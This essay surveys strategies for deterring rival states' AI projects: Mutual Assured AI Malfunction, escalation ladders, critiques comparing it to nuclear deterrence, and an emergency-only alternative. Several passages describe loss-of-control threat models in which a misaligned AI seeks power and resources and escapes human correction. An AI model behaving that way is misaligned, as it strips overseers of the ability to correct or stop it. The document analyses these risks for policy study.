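# Deterring AI Development When Catastrophe or a Rival's Dominance Seems Imminent

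## What it means to deter AI development

Deterring AI development means using threats to persuade a government not to build, or let its companies build, an AI system that other governments consider too dangerous. Strategists took most of the vocabulary from Cold War nuclear debates. The decision is hardest when a government has evidence that a rival's AI project may soon produce a system that nobody can control, or one that would let the rival dominate everyone else, and knows of no good way to limit either danger once the system exists. It must choose whether to threaten the project, negotiate, speed up its own work or wait for better evidence, and any of these choices could end badly.

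*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), recommends that the US government run a scenario exercise on when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that performs at a human level on a wide variety of tasks. The Malaysian newspaper The Star covered this more bluntly under the headline *US urged to consider military strikes to stop China achieving AGI first* (2026), with espionage and cyber operations in the line below. CNAS also notes that the US and Chinese leaders discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks.

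### The two dangers

Loss of control means that humans can no longer correct or stop a powerful AI system. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, give the usual account of how it could happen. Developers end up with a system whose goals conflict with human ones. Power and resources help with almost any goal, so the system learns to seek them, and if it is more capable than the people overseeing it, they may be unable to take that power back.

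A decisive strategic advantage (DSA) is a lead in technology and power large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. In 2014, the philosopher Nick Bostrom set the threshold at "complete world domination". A DSA is expected to come through the economy, as AI takes over most labor, large groups of AI systems speed up growth and invention, and the resulting superiority becomes military. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) adds the condition that the holder can keep its position indefinitely. This is harder to meet, because a country could win one confrontation with the help of AI and lose its lead a few years later. Other governments most fear that the holder would use a DSA to undermine their country's survival, which the paper calls "trampling".

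Superintelligence is AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses almost the same definition but confines it to economically relevant domains. Superintelligence is a higher threshold than AGI, though neither term marks the exact point at which a project becomes dangerous. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum allow that another level of ability, general or specialized, might be enough for a decisive strategic advantage (DSA). Much of the worry about speed concerns intelligence recursion, in which many AI systems conduct AI research fully autonomously and design their successors. If each generation produced a better one faster than human researchers could, a small lead might become a large one before rivals could respond.

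A decisive strategic advantage (DSA) threatens everyone except its holder, who has strong reason to want it. Loss of control would ruin the builder too, so a government that took the risk seriously would have its own reason to stop. A threat is still needed if the builder thinks the risk is small or fears that someone else will finish first.

Threats also have to work early. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) argues that deterrence requires an adversary that can perceive a threat, weigh the costs and change course. A powerful AI system already outside human control may do none of this in the way a government does. The threat must therefore be directed at the state that hosts the project, while that state can still switch it off.

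### The parts of a threat

Deterrence means persuading someone not to act by threatening to make the act fail or leave them worse off. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that favors halting the development of smarter-than-human AI, published *Refining MAIM* in 2025. The essay breaks deterrence into parts and illustrates them with the defense of Taiwan.

The United States, often together with allies, wants to deter China from a large-scale attack on Taiwan. The red line, meaning the activity or threshold that would trigger the threatened response, is the start of such an attack. It is implicit because Washington follows a policy of "strategic ambiguity" and does not promise outright to fight. The threat combines possible military intervention with severe economic consequences.

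Beijing then has to believe that the United States has the means to carry out its threat (capability) and would do so despite the harm to itself (will). Will is usually more doubtful than capability when a state promises to fight for another state. Biddle (2020), in *Coercion Theory*, an introduction for practitioners, recalls that during the Cold War nobody could be sure the United States would risk a nuclear strike on its own territory to protect Paris or Bonn. American leaders spent decades trying to make their promise to defend allies believable.

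Even a believable threat deters only if the threatened harm outweighs what the other side expects to gain, and if the other side weighs the two when deciding. MIRI requires only that consequences affect the decision, not that the other side be perfectly rational.

The same parts fit an AI project less well. An invasion of Taiwan is both the unwanted act and, roughly, the red line, and the whole world would see it begin. In AI, the unwanted act is completing a system that escapes control or confers dominance, and outsiders may not see that happen. The red line therefore has to be an earlier activity that rivals can observe, so that they know when to act, and that a project cannot avoid on its way to the dangerous system. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks has proposed intelligence recursion as an example of such a line.

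### Denial and punishment

A state deters by denial when it threatens to make an unwanted act fail, and by punishment when it threatens a penalty beyond the act's failure. Supplying weapons to an ally so that it can beat back an invasion is denial, and threatening the invader with economic sanctions is punishment. A state can use both, or hold punishment in reserve in case denial fails. According to Biddle, NATO had fewer ground forces than the Warsaw Pact during the Cold War, so it relied on nuclear weapons both to stop a Soviet advance and to punish the Soviet Union for one.

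Applied to AI, denial means threatening to disable the project through covert sabotage, cyberattack or open military force. Punishment means threatening something else the rival values, through sanctions or attacks on unrelated assets. MIRI draws on a rule of thumb from the deterrence literature that credible denial tends to be more stable and less likely to escalate than punishment. But denial may be too weak a threat unless it makes the project's failure almost certain. A state that expects sabotage to delay its project by only a few months may decide to tolerate it.

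Applying the rule from the Taiwan case to AI also requires care. Denial in the Taiwan case mostly means defending territory against an invader. An AI project is inside the rival's own borders, so denial requires acting there. Although the purpose is narrow, the rival's government may see the action as an ordinary attack on its soil.

Threatening to sabotage a project also differs from sabotaging it. A threat is coercion, which succeeds only if the rival decides to comply. The economist Thomas Schelling called the alternative "brute force", which takes or destroys something without needing anyone's consent. A strike that only removed a rival's ability to continue would be brute force, and deterrence would already have failed. A limited strike can be partly coercive if its main purpose is to show that worse will follow.

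### Stopping something that has already begun

Compellence means using threats to make someone stop or undo what they are already doing. Schelling coined the word in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, because English had no good opposite for deterrence. The two differ in timing and in who has to move first. A state can deter by laying a minefield, for example, and waiting, preferably forever. To compel, it has to start something that will stop only when the other side gives way. In one of Schelling's illustrations, a driver deters another by parking across the road, which leaves the other to decide whether to collide. To compel a parked car to move, a driver must get up so much speed that only the parked driver can still prevent the crash.

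This makes compellence harder in several ways:

- It needs a deadline. With too little time the other side cannot comply, and with too much it has no need to.
- It needs a definite demand. "Stop where you are" is simple, but "go back" raises the question of how far.
- It needs assurances. The other side must believe that the pressure will end if it gives in and that a second demand will not follow the first.
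- Compliance is public. A deterred state can say it never meant to act, whereas a compelled state visibly submits, and leaders will pay a good deal to avoid that.

Biddle cites the political scientist Alexander Downes, who reviewed five empirical studies and concluded that compellence succeeds only about 35 percent of the time. The figure is a rough guide, since it predates any confrontation over AI. There is no comparably clear figure for deterrence, because when a state holds back, nobody can be certain that the threat was the reason.

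A threat against an AI project may begin as deterrence and turn into compellence as the project advances. Schelling observed that a threat to deter someone from continuing an activity is partly compellent, since the other side now has to change its behavior. This shift occurred in the Cuban missile crisis. The United States had warned the Soviet Union against placing weapons in Cuba, but it placed them there anyway. The Soviet Union could then leave its missiles in place and wait, while President Kennedy had to make the next move.

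A government with strong evidence that a dangerous system is close will usually be in Kennedy's position, because the evidence comes from a project that is already funded, staffed and running. The government has to set a deadline before the project finishes, and it may not know when that will be. "Stop" is also a less exact demand for AI research than it was for spy flights, which either cross a border or do not. Schelling warned that even a demand to cease entirely becomes ambiguous when the activity is complex, ill defined and hard to observe. A halted project can also restart, so the demand is for continuing good behavior, which requires a pledge or a threat that the other side knows can return. The state that halts will also want to know that its rival is not using the pause to finish first.

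The difficulty depends partly on how a government frames its demand. Telling a rival to dismantle a project is pure compellence. A demand that lets the rival keep what it has but forbids it to begin intelligence recursion is closer to deterrence, because the rival has not yet taken the forbidden step. This second demand is easier to obey, and to obey without drawing attention, provided both sides can tell where intelligence recursion begins.

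If threats fail and a government attacks, strategists call the attack preemptive if it aims to forestall a strike the attacker believes is about to happen, and preventive if it aims to stop a rival from gaining a dangerous capability later. Most attacks on an unfinished AI project would be preventive, since the project is not itself an attack. The case for calling one preemptive would be stronger if the attacker had good reason to expect the finished system to be used against it immediately, and much of the legal question depends on what counts as "imminent". Fear of either kind of attack can also do damage because, as Schelling noted, an enemy who thinks an attack is coming regardless has more reason to do the forbidden thing, and to do it sooner.

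### Why an AI project has physical targets

A finished AI model is a very large file of numbers, which its owners can copy and store in several places. But Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) says that training a frontier model, one of the most capable, requires massive clusters of specialized chips in large data centers, which consume vast amounts of electricity and need elaborate cooling. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* reports that such sites draw hundreds of megawatts, stand at known addresses, and can hold tens of thousands of processors in one building. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, in a 2026 report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, put this year's spending on computing clusters by the biggest US technology companies at about $670 billion,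 or about 2 percent of the country's GDP.

AI development depends on physical infrastructure that a rival can find and threaten. Data centers are expensive to hide and often physically vulnerable, according to Brookings, and their owners cannot quickly replace them. On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data center facilities in the Middle East in response to Operation Epic Fury, a US military operation. Iran's state media said the Revolutionary Guards chose the facility in Bahrain because it supported American military and intelligence work. The strikes are evidence that a state will attack data centers in wartime, but they provide little evidence about whether a state would take the larger step of attacking them in peacetime to halt an AI project.

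AI progress also depends on more than data centers. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point to better algorithms and better hardware, neither of which requires gathering huge numbers of chips in one place. With enough such progress, and with methods for spreading training across many sites, a project could eventually pass today's frontier without a giant data center. So although data centers are a real target, AI projects may become less vulnerable than they are now.

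### The positions and what divides them

Writers on the subject fall into four broad camps:

- Supporters of a standing threat want, or already see, a standoff called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which rivals sabotage any state's bid for AI dominance.
- Others would keep deterrence for emergencies, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think it especially worth considering when substantive evidence points to an imminent catastrophe or an adversary's DSA and there is still little ability to limit the risk.
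- A treaty backed by force would have states agree to halt the most dangerous work, with military action against violators as a last resort, as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes.
- Opponents of threats would rather win the race, reassure rivals through visible restraint, or make society resilient enough to withstand what comes.

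People in different camps often share the same values and disagree about the facts. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, recasts the argument for forcible prevention as three claims leading to two conclusions, so that readers can examine each claim separately. The wider dispute comes apart in a similar way, into five questions:

1. Can a government know that loss of control or a rival's dominance is imminent, and know it early enough to act?
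2. Would a lead in AI bring lasting dominance, or could rivals catch up or defend themselves?
3. How long would sabotage delay a state determined to continue?
4. What could anyone do with the added time that would make the eventual system safer?
5. Would the threats restrain rivals, or would they start the war that everyone hoped to avoid?

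## The case for a standing threat of mutual sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes the best-known case for a standing threat of mutual sabotage. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang was running Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers, when the paper came out in March 2025. They call this threat Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD). Under MAD, each Cold War superpower could destroy the other even after absorbing a nuclear attack, so neither dared to launch one. Their strategy also includes keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and staying economically competitive.

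### The argument step by step

MAIM starts from what states are likely to do when they fear for their survival:

1. A state that hurries to build superintelligence may lose control of it, which would endanger every other state too.
2. If the state keeps control, it can dominate its competitors, so they are in danger anyway.
3. Competitors who see this coming will act to disable the project.
4. Every state knows this, so none makes an outright bid for dominance.

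A government that accepts this reasoning does not need to know whether superintelligence can be controlled before opposing a rival's attempt to build it. If the rival succeeds in building it, competitors lose whether the rival uses it to dominate them or loses control of it. The rival's allies have less to fear from its dominance, but they would also suffer if it lost control.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, later explained why even a well-controlled superintelligence would frighten other governments. Hendrycks and Khoja worry less about any particular weapon than about how fast the superintelligence's owner could invent and field new ones, perhaps including some that undermine nuclear deterrence. Promises of good behavior would not help much, and they point out that Russia would take little comfort from an American assurance of peaceful use.

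However, the danger depends on the gap between states' AI capabilities, not on how capable the leading system is. Delaney notes that reaching superintelligence a week before China would not automatically make the United States supreme, and that China is unlikely to lose its standing if its own AI stays nearly as good. Hendrycks and Khoja expect intelligence recursion to create such a gap.

Hendrycks and Khoja say that the relevant agencies need little encouragement to sabotage a rival's AI project, because spying on rivals' technology and preparing to disrupt it are already their job. The targets are also exposed, at least for now. The hardware gives off too much heat to hide underground easily, most AI companies have lax security, and the supply chain for the best chips is fragile. A state could fix these weaknesses, but it would have to divert time and money from its research. How much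 delay sabotage would cause is disputed.

It is harder to show that sabotage would lead to restraint, because that depends on the builder's choices rather than its competitors'. Delaney restates the argument for the case in which the United States leads and China wants to stop it. China expects a unilateral American superintelligence to drive the Communist Party from power or end China's standing as a great power. China therefore sabotages American projects, and the United States backs down because it does not want a third world war. This last claim could be false even if the first two are true. Washington might take Chinese warnings for a bluff, since Beijing has issued many "final warnings" that came to nothing, or American leaders might refuse to look weak. Delaney suggests that the United States could make yielding easier by saying that it has slowed down because of its own safety concerns.

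### Whether a bid for dominance is an act of war

Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the RAND Corporation objected that a threat to sabotage another state's AI development is "unilateral and coercive." Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the state seeking total dominance is the aggressor. They argue that other states may regard its attempt as an act of war, and that sabotage can be a proportionate form of self-defense.

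Hendrycks and Khoja concede that few people see it this way today. Governments treat AI training as normal commercial activity. But they expect norms to follow strategic realities, and observe that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. Once security officials understand what superintelligence could do, they argue, states will find it easy to justify, at home and abroad, disrupting a rival's project.

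This is more a forecast about opinion than a claim about existing law. It is plausible, but it raises two difficulties. First, a company pursuing profit and a government pursuing dominance may build much the same thing, so other states would have to infer the intention. Second, a government that believed it was the victim of an act of war might go beyond sabotage. The label "act of war" would make both a limited response and a much larger one easier to justify.

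### Prediction and recommendation

MAIM is partly a description of the world and partly advice, and readers have often confused the two. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, an April 2025 critique, found it unclear which Hendrycks and colleagues intended. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney were writing from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, and they confined themselves to the description. Delaney's later review of the debate says that the original paper defended both:

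- The descriptive claim is that MAIM is already the default. AI projects are vulnerable, rivals have the means and motive to disable them, and so no state can safely make a bid for superintelligence alone.
- The normative claim is that states should preserve and stabilize this condition, because it is the safest realistic route to superintelligence.

The claim that states will sabotage each other's AI projects could be true without the claim that the threat of sabotage makes the world safer, and vice versa. If China would never attack an American data center, the first claim would be wrong, but someone could still think the world would be safer if China made the threat. Someone could also believe that the attacks are coming and want to prevent them.

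The description and the recommendation also need different evidence. Observers can test the description against what governments say, plan and do. The recommendation requires comparing outcomes, and Delaney sets out three scenarios for doing so. If the standoff works, its value is the chance of making AI safe with the added time, multiplied by the value of a future that China and the United States share. If China makes no threats and the United States races ahead, the value is the chance of making AI safe without that time, multiplied by the value of a future under American dominance. If the standoff escalates to nuclear war, the value depends on how bad that war would be. People who agree on the facts about China's intentions may still disagree about these values.

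Accepting the recommendation would have odd consequences for the leading country, since few governments try to help their adversaries sabotage them. Delaney lists several policies that it implies for the United States. One is to stop short of the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals can see into American projects and disable them without resorting to missiles. Another is to make China more aware of the dangers of a race, which would give it more reason to sabotage American projects.

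### The escalation ladder

Hendrycks and colleagues do not imagine that a state would begin with missiles. They describe an escalation ladder, an ordered set of responses, which runs roughly as follows:

| Response | Strategic purpose |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Learn what the rival is building and how far it has got |
| Covert sabotage | Slow or spoil the project without an open confrontation |
| Overt cyberattack | Disrupt the project visibly and show willingness to go further |
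| Physical attack on AI facilities | Disable the project by force if lesser measures fail |
| Wider hostilities | Threaten other things the rival values |

They think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary. Delaney also expects states to be much less willing to take more severe measures, but extends the list to violence against researchers and the use of nuclear weapons. So escalation has no obvious stopping point before one side gives in.

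Most steps on the ladder are forms of denial, but wider hostilities are a form of punishment. A state needs espionage to decide whether the other responses are justified, though espionage is not a threat in itself.

According to Hendrycks and Khoja, a state can also escalate through the lower rungs to show growing alarm and a readiness to go further, which leaves time to negotiate. They think this holds even for a rival determined to race. Threats aimed at intelligence recursion might steer it toward less risky methods, and preparing to withstand sabotage would drain its research budget. If it hardened its facilities and refused all talks, other governments would have clearer evidence of its intentions before they considered anything drastic.

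In a comment on Wildeford and Delaney's article, a defender of the paper suggests that stealing a rival's model could count as a maiming attack, the paper's term for an attack on an AI project, because theft narrows the gap between the two states. Theft would reduce the danger of dominance, but it would not prevent loss of control and could make it more likely by putting the same dangerous system in more hands. A government that feared both outcomes would have to decide which it feared more before choosing between copying a model and disabling the project.

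### Keeping the standoff stable

States that merely reserve the right to sabotage one another could easily start a conflict by mistake, so Hendrycks and colleagues propose measures to make the arrangement more predictable. The simplest is for states to discuss the escalation ladder in advance. If each side knows what the other is prepared to do, and why, it is less likely to mistake an attempt to disable one project for the start of a general war.

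Another measure is to build large data centers in remote places. The nuclear powers put missile silos far from cities, partly so that an attack on the silos would not have to kill a city's population. Building data centers remotely would likewise reduce the deaths from a strike. This would make the threat of a strike more believable, because leaders hesitate to order an attack that kills thousands of civilians, but it would also make an actual strike more tempting.

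Under the proposal, states would also avoid fortifying AI projects in ways that rivals would see as a drastic escalation. A rival that sees a project move into a hardened site may conclude that it has to strike soon or lose the chance. Arms control offers a precedent for deliberately staying vulnerable. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missile defenses so that each would remain exposed to the other's missiles. The treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002, which shows that such limits can hold for decades but also that one side can end them.

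Such a limit suits data centers less well than it suited missile defenses. Data centers also serve ordinary businesses, and the security that keeps out a foreign intelligence service also keeps out criminals. Hendrycks and colleagues want strong protection against theft by terrorists, which is hard to reconcile with leaving projects open to sabotage. A state could try to do both by securing its projects against everyone except the best-equipped governments. It would then depend on a fairly small gap between what those governments can break into and what others can, and new tools for attack or defense could close that gap.

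Transparency would help governments tell a dangerous project from a data center used to answer customers' questions. The threat of sabotage gives each state a reason to be transparent, since a state that can show its work is harmless is less likely to have it sabotaged. One admittedly speculative proposal is AI-assisted inspection, in which an AI system would examine the work inside a facility and report only whether it complied with the agreed limits, so that inspectors would not learn commercial or military secrets. States might eventually also share an off-switch that would let them halt a dangerous project without attacking it.

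Inspections and shared controls need consent, unlike spying and sabotage, which supporters can point to when they say that MAIM exists already. States would also have to trust that the inspecting AI did what its designers claimed. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that only minimal forms of MAIM can work without new treaties. They think deterrence would lead to agreement because fear of sabotage would give wary governments the strong reason they need to build a verification system quickly.

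### How the standoff would end

MAIM is meant to delay superintelligence rather than ban it permanently. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that states would use the delay to grow richer from less dangerous AI. Prosperity and trade would give leaders more to lose from conflict and could ease tensions. States could then undertake an intelligence recursion together, slowly and under multilateral supervision, with little tolerance for risk and an agreement on how to share the benefits.

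Under this plan, activity that should trigger sabotage today becomes acceptable later if several states supervise it. For Hendrycks and Khoja, MAIM therefore has to hold off a destabilizing project only "for some years," until a regime with better verification can replace MAIM. It need not match MAD's record of helping to prevent nuclear war for decades.

But the parties would still have to agree on when superintelligence was safe enough to build, who would supervise the work and what each would receive. Countries with weak AI industries would care a great deal about their share. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves warn that a state such as Russia might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of stealing the best models or disrupting their development. The leader also has a reason to refuse. Wildeford and Delaney note that accepting MAIM would lock in the current balance of power, and that the United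 States may not want to give up the chance to use AI to make the world more liberal and democratic.

### How far MAIM resembles nuclear deterrence

The paper invited comparison with MAD, and that comparison is the focus of Wildeford and Delaney's critique. They list seven features that make nuclear retaliation nearly certain and find that MAIM lacks or may lack each of them.

| What makes nuclear deterrence work | The difficulty with AI |
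|---|---|
| A nuclear launch is an unmistakable trigger | AI improves gradually, and no single step plainly calls for a response |
| The target can see the attack coming | Developers might hide a project, and outsiders may misjudge one they can see |
| The target knows who attacked | Advanced AI could imitate another state's methods |
| The ability to retaliate survives a first strike | Nobody knows what future AI attacks would leave intact |
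| Retaliation almost certainly gets through | Sabotage may fail, and developers can rebuild or move elsewhere |
| Weapons do not launch themselves | An advanced AI system might escape human control |
| Both sides understand all of this | Governments do not yet operate by MAIM's rules |

They judge that a clear trigger, visibility, attribution and mutual understanding are missing, and that the other conditions are uncertain. Gradual progress is a particular problem because the leader can use what strategists call salami tactics, advancing in steps too small to seem worth a confrontation. The dispute over where to draw the red line belongs with the proposals for a treaty.

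The critics' most damaging point is that a rival can deter the sabotage itself. In its 2018 nuclear posture review, the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China would have to weigh that threat before attacking an American AI project, and might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. Wildeford and Delaney sketch a strategy in which the United States rejects MAIM, promises massive retaliation for any maiming attack, hardens its AI projects and makes their progress hard to follow. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM would be without strong agreement about triggers and responses.

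### The reply that MAIM rests on preemption

Hendrycks and Khoja say that these objections hold MAIM to the wrong standard. MAD works by retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM works by preemption. A state disables a rival's AI project when it looks like an imminent threat. MAIM therefore needs no guaranteed second strike, and it can work even if nobody learns who carried out the sabotage, because the risk of failure still discourages the builder.

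This reply is partly right, because some of the seven features concern attacks by AI systems, whereas MAIM is about attacks on AI projects. The commenter on Wildeford and Delaney's article makes the same complaint. The confusion was understandable, since the original paper drew the parallel with MAD and used the phrase "retaliatory response" in its conclusion. Hendrycks and Khoja could also have put more emphasis on an advantage of preemption. Once a nuclear attack has destroyed a country's cities, retaliating no longer protects them, and Cold War strategists worried that a leader might see no point in it. Disabling an unfinished AI project still protects the state that does it, so in that respect a threat of sabotage is easier to believe than a threat of nuclear revenge.

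Without the threat of retaliation, deterrence depends more on the chance that sabotage succeeds. Rehman and colleagues argued that a state which halts its AI program loses about as much as a state whose rivals wreck it, so the threat of sabotage adds little reason to halt. Suppose that success would leave a state 100 better off than stopping, and that a wrecked project would leave it 5 worse off, because of wasted spending and repairs. If *p* is the chance that the project survives sabotage, racing is better on average than stopping when 100*p* is greater than 5(1 − *p*), or when *p* is above roughly 5 percent, so sabotage would have to work more than about 95 percent of the time to deter the state. If rivals could also impose a penalty that raised the loss from 5 to 100, racing would be better on average only if the project had a more than even chance of surviving.

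The numbers are only illustrative, and a builder that feared losing control of its own system would value finishing much less. Still, denial by itself must be very reliable to deter a state that expects an enormous gain. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that MAIM is useful even if the state races anyway, because sabotage and guarding against it would slow the project. That may be true, but it supports sabotage as a way to slow the project more than as a deterrent.

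Only some responses depend on the target knowing who is responsible. Anonymous sabotage can lower a project's chances of success, and because it spares the saboteur from retaliation, the difficulty of tracing attacks may make them more likely. But Hendrycks and Khoja also want early sabotage to show the builder that it has crossed a line, and the builder cannot learn that from an engineering failure with no known cause. An anonymous saboteur also cannot give the assurances that compellence requires or threaten wider hostilities. Physical attacks, the most forceful way to disable a project, would leave little doubt about the attacker and so carry the greatest risk of retaliation.

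A clear trigger matters more for preemption than for retaliation, because a country that preempts has to predict what a project will become rather than respond to something that has already happened. Hendrycks and Khoja propose intelligence recursion as a red line and argue that some ambiguity can be useful, just as the United States has never specified exactly which cyberattack would bring a nuclear response. But a state cannot act on even a well-chosen red line if it cannot see the activity, which is the main objection in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025).

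Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear program, but that case also shows MAIM's limits. Attacks on an unfinished program are usually preventive rather than preemptive. Iran kept enriching uranium despite years of threats and sabotage, until Israel and the United States bombed and badly damaged its nuclear sites in June 2025. Iran also had no nuclear weapons to respond with, which China and the United States both have.

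The two sides respond least directly to each other on the risk of war. Hendrycks and Khoja maintain that poor intelligence and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that their measures would at least impose some order. This is a fair answer to anyone who compares MAIM with a peaceful alternative, but it does not address Wildeford and Delaney's point about the 2018 posture review, because a state that expects nuclear retaliation for sabotage may never carry it out, however orderly the escalation ladder.

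### Whether states already behave this way

More than a year and a half of statements from governments and their advisers can now be checked against the descriptive claim. The CNAS report of August 2026 is one sign that American strategists take forcible prevention seriously. But Jacob Stokes, who wrote it and formerly worked in the White House, told an online event that US agencies should start assessing what intelligence they would need to justify such action. That advice would be strange if the United States already had a settled policy of sabotaging dangerous AI projects.

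Coverage of the report made it sound more like a threat. Wilkins (2026) summarized it as a call for drills, but under the headline *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*. On the same day, the Chinese portal China.com ran *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议“军事打击”中国数据中心* (2026) ("'Reckless in the extreme': US think tank even proposes 'military strikes' on Chinese data centers"). The portal said that the report reeked of gunpowder and openly discussed strikes and other extreme measures to stop China from achieving AGI first. This gives Chinese readers only an imprecise idea of what might provoke an attack, since Hendrycks and Khoja themselves regard "AGI" as too empty a threshold to shape a rival's expectations.

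Chinese officials have also voiced alarm about American AI. *We're all going to die?* (Gunitsky, 2026) mentions a September 2026 article in which China's state security minister warned of serious risks to Chinese infrastructure. A government with such fears has a motive to watch American projects closely. But MAIM depends on something closer to a fear that American AI will end China's independence, which is much broader than a fear that it will damage infrastructure. Delaney adds that influential people in China are more doubtful than their American counterparts that today's approach to AI will lead to superintelligence.

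Some American security advice conflicts directly with mutual vulnerability. *AI Security Priorities*, a research agenda from July 2026, recommends a national strategy to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging American AI, with sanctions and diplomatic consequences for those that try, and says this would fill a significant gap in US policy. Under MAIM, a rival's ability to spy on and disable American projects helps keep the peace, whereas the agenda treats those acts as hostile and aims to prevent them. If the United States followed this advice, it would move toward the posture that Wildeford and Delaney described as the alternative to MAIM.

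In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (October 2026), Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction as long as they lack concrete evidence of it. They doubt that cyberattacks would be enough to eliminate a rival's program, and find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over "ostensibly harmless activity." But they note that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and they think leaders might accept such a risk again to keep a rival from gaining a DSA, especially if the rival's best AI systems were visibly and rapidly improving themselves. On that view, MAIM is a better guide to how governments might act late in a race than to how they act now.

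## The case for deterrence only in an emergency

If leaders would risk a confrontation over AI only late in a race, threats made earlier may cause alarm without restraining anyone. One answer is to save deterrence for an emergency, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum come closest to this position. They think deterrence deserves the most attention when substantive evidence shows that an AI catastrophe or an adversary's decisive strategic advantage is imminent, and governments still can do little to limit the risk. In most other circumstances, they find it unclear whether a government should pursue deterrence.

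This is a modest claim. They say that deterrence is "especially important to consider" in an emergency, not that a government should then use it. They are more confident about international cooperation. Their final payoff table, which counts the benefits of cooperation, ranks mutual restraint above even a unilateral win. Their October 2026 paper with Rendall does not include deterrence among its ways to avert a race.

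Still, the conditional view is attractive because it would limit the risk of a misjudged attack. Under MAIM, states would live with the threat of sabotage all the time, and each year would bring some risk of such an attack, even when no project was close to anything dangerous. A government that kept its threats for an emergency would run most of that risk only when it had the most to gain from deterrence.

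### What would count as an emergency

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum call a risk catastrophic if it could kill at least 100 million people or do comparable moral harm. They list five such risks from AI:

- a misaligned AGI takes power from humans
- someone who controls an AGI uses it for malevolent ends
- states fight a preventive war over AGI
- a series of AI-driven disruptions ends in the collapse of society
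- people gradually hand power to AI systems that each behave as intended.

Threats are much better suited to some of these catastrophes than to others. Either of the first two could come from a single project, so a rival could demand that the project stop. The last two would build up across whole economies, so there would be no single project to threaten and no clear date on which they became imminent. Threatening to attack AI projects could also itself cause a preventive war. In practice, then, the conditional argument applies mainly to loss of control of a particular system or its deliberate misuse.

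The condition about limiting the risk means that evidence of a project's danger would not be enough to justify deterrence if its developers could reliably contain the system, or if other states could protect themselves from its owner. A government might also meet the condition for one danger but not the other. For example, it might be confident of catching up with a rival but not know how to control what both were building.

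Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not say how strong the evidence must be or how soon a threat must be to count as "imminent." A government would have to settle both before turning their view into policy.

### Why the delay would be temporary

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect deterrence to slow AI development for a while, but think it implausible that deterrence would halt it permanently. As algorithms and hardware improve, projects depend less on giant data centers, so threats against those data centers gradually become less effective. They contrast AI with nuclear weapons, which change much less. They think eventual escalation would be quite plausible if rivals kept up their threats regardless.

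Because deterrence can delay AI development for only a limited period, there is a reason to save it for when delay matters most. But waiting is also risky, because deterrence would hold AI at roughly the level it had reached when the threat took effect. Years before an emergency, the best existing systems would still be far from dangerous, but during one they would be so close that a small algorithmic improvement might be enough to make them dangerous.

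Deterrence also requires the builder to believe already that going ahead carries a substantial risk of sabotage or military escalation. According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, this mostly depends on whether the builder thinks its *rivals* see further development either as extremely dangerous or as a route to a DSA. Chinese leaders could be deterred without fearing superintelligence themselves, if they were sure that American leaders feared it. Deterrence could fail if somebody important "doesn't get the word," a phrase associated with the Cuban missile crisis.

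Governments would have years to come to believe a standing threat, but perhaps only weeks to believe one made in an emergency. In the RAND essay *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr finds that neither superpower yet thinks in these terms. American officials assume that they are ahead and can stay there. Chinese experts mostly see a gradual contest, in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. Mazarr allows that a single, profound threshold could change this. An emergency might therefore lead both governments to believe the threat, but they would then be learning the rules of the standoff during it.

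### When catastrophe is near

A builder that is about to lose control of its AI system will be among the victims, so evidence of the danger can partly replace a threat. Rendall and colleagues point out that no state has an interest in a rival losing control, so all have reason to share solutions. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, which hinder the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. A government that found a serious flaw in a rival's AI system might tell the rival for the same reason.

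*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* works this out with a model of two states that each choose to race or pause. Racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. A safe victory is worth 1, and an uncontrolled superintelligence costs *C*, which can be greater than 1 because extinction would be worse than losing a contest. The outcome depends on *C*, on the gap between the two states and on how much the winner gains. The model has four possible results, and a threat would have different work to do in each:

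| Result in the model | What the states do | What a threat could add |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Harmony | Both pause out of self-interest | Little, since neither wants to race |
| Trust | Each prefers a mutual pause but fears that the other will cheat | Some confidence that cheating will fail |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the laggard races | A reason for the laggard to stop |
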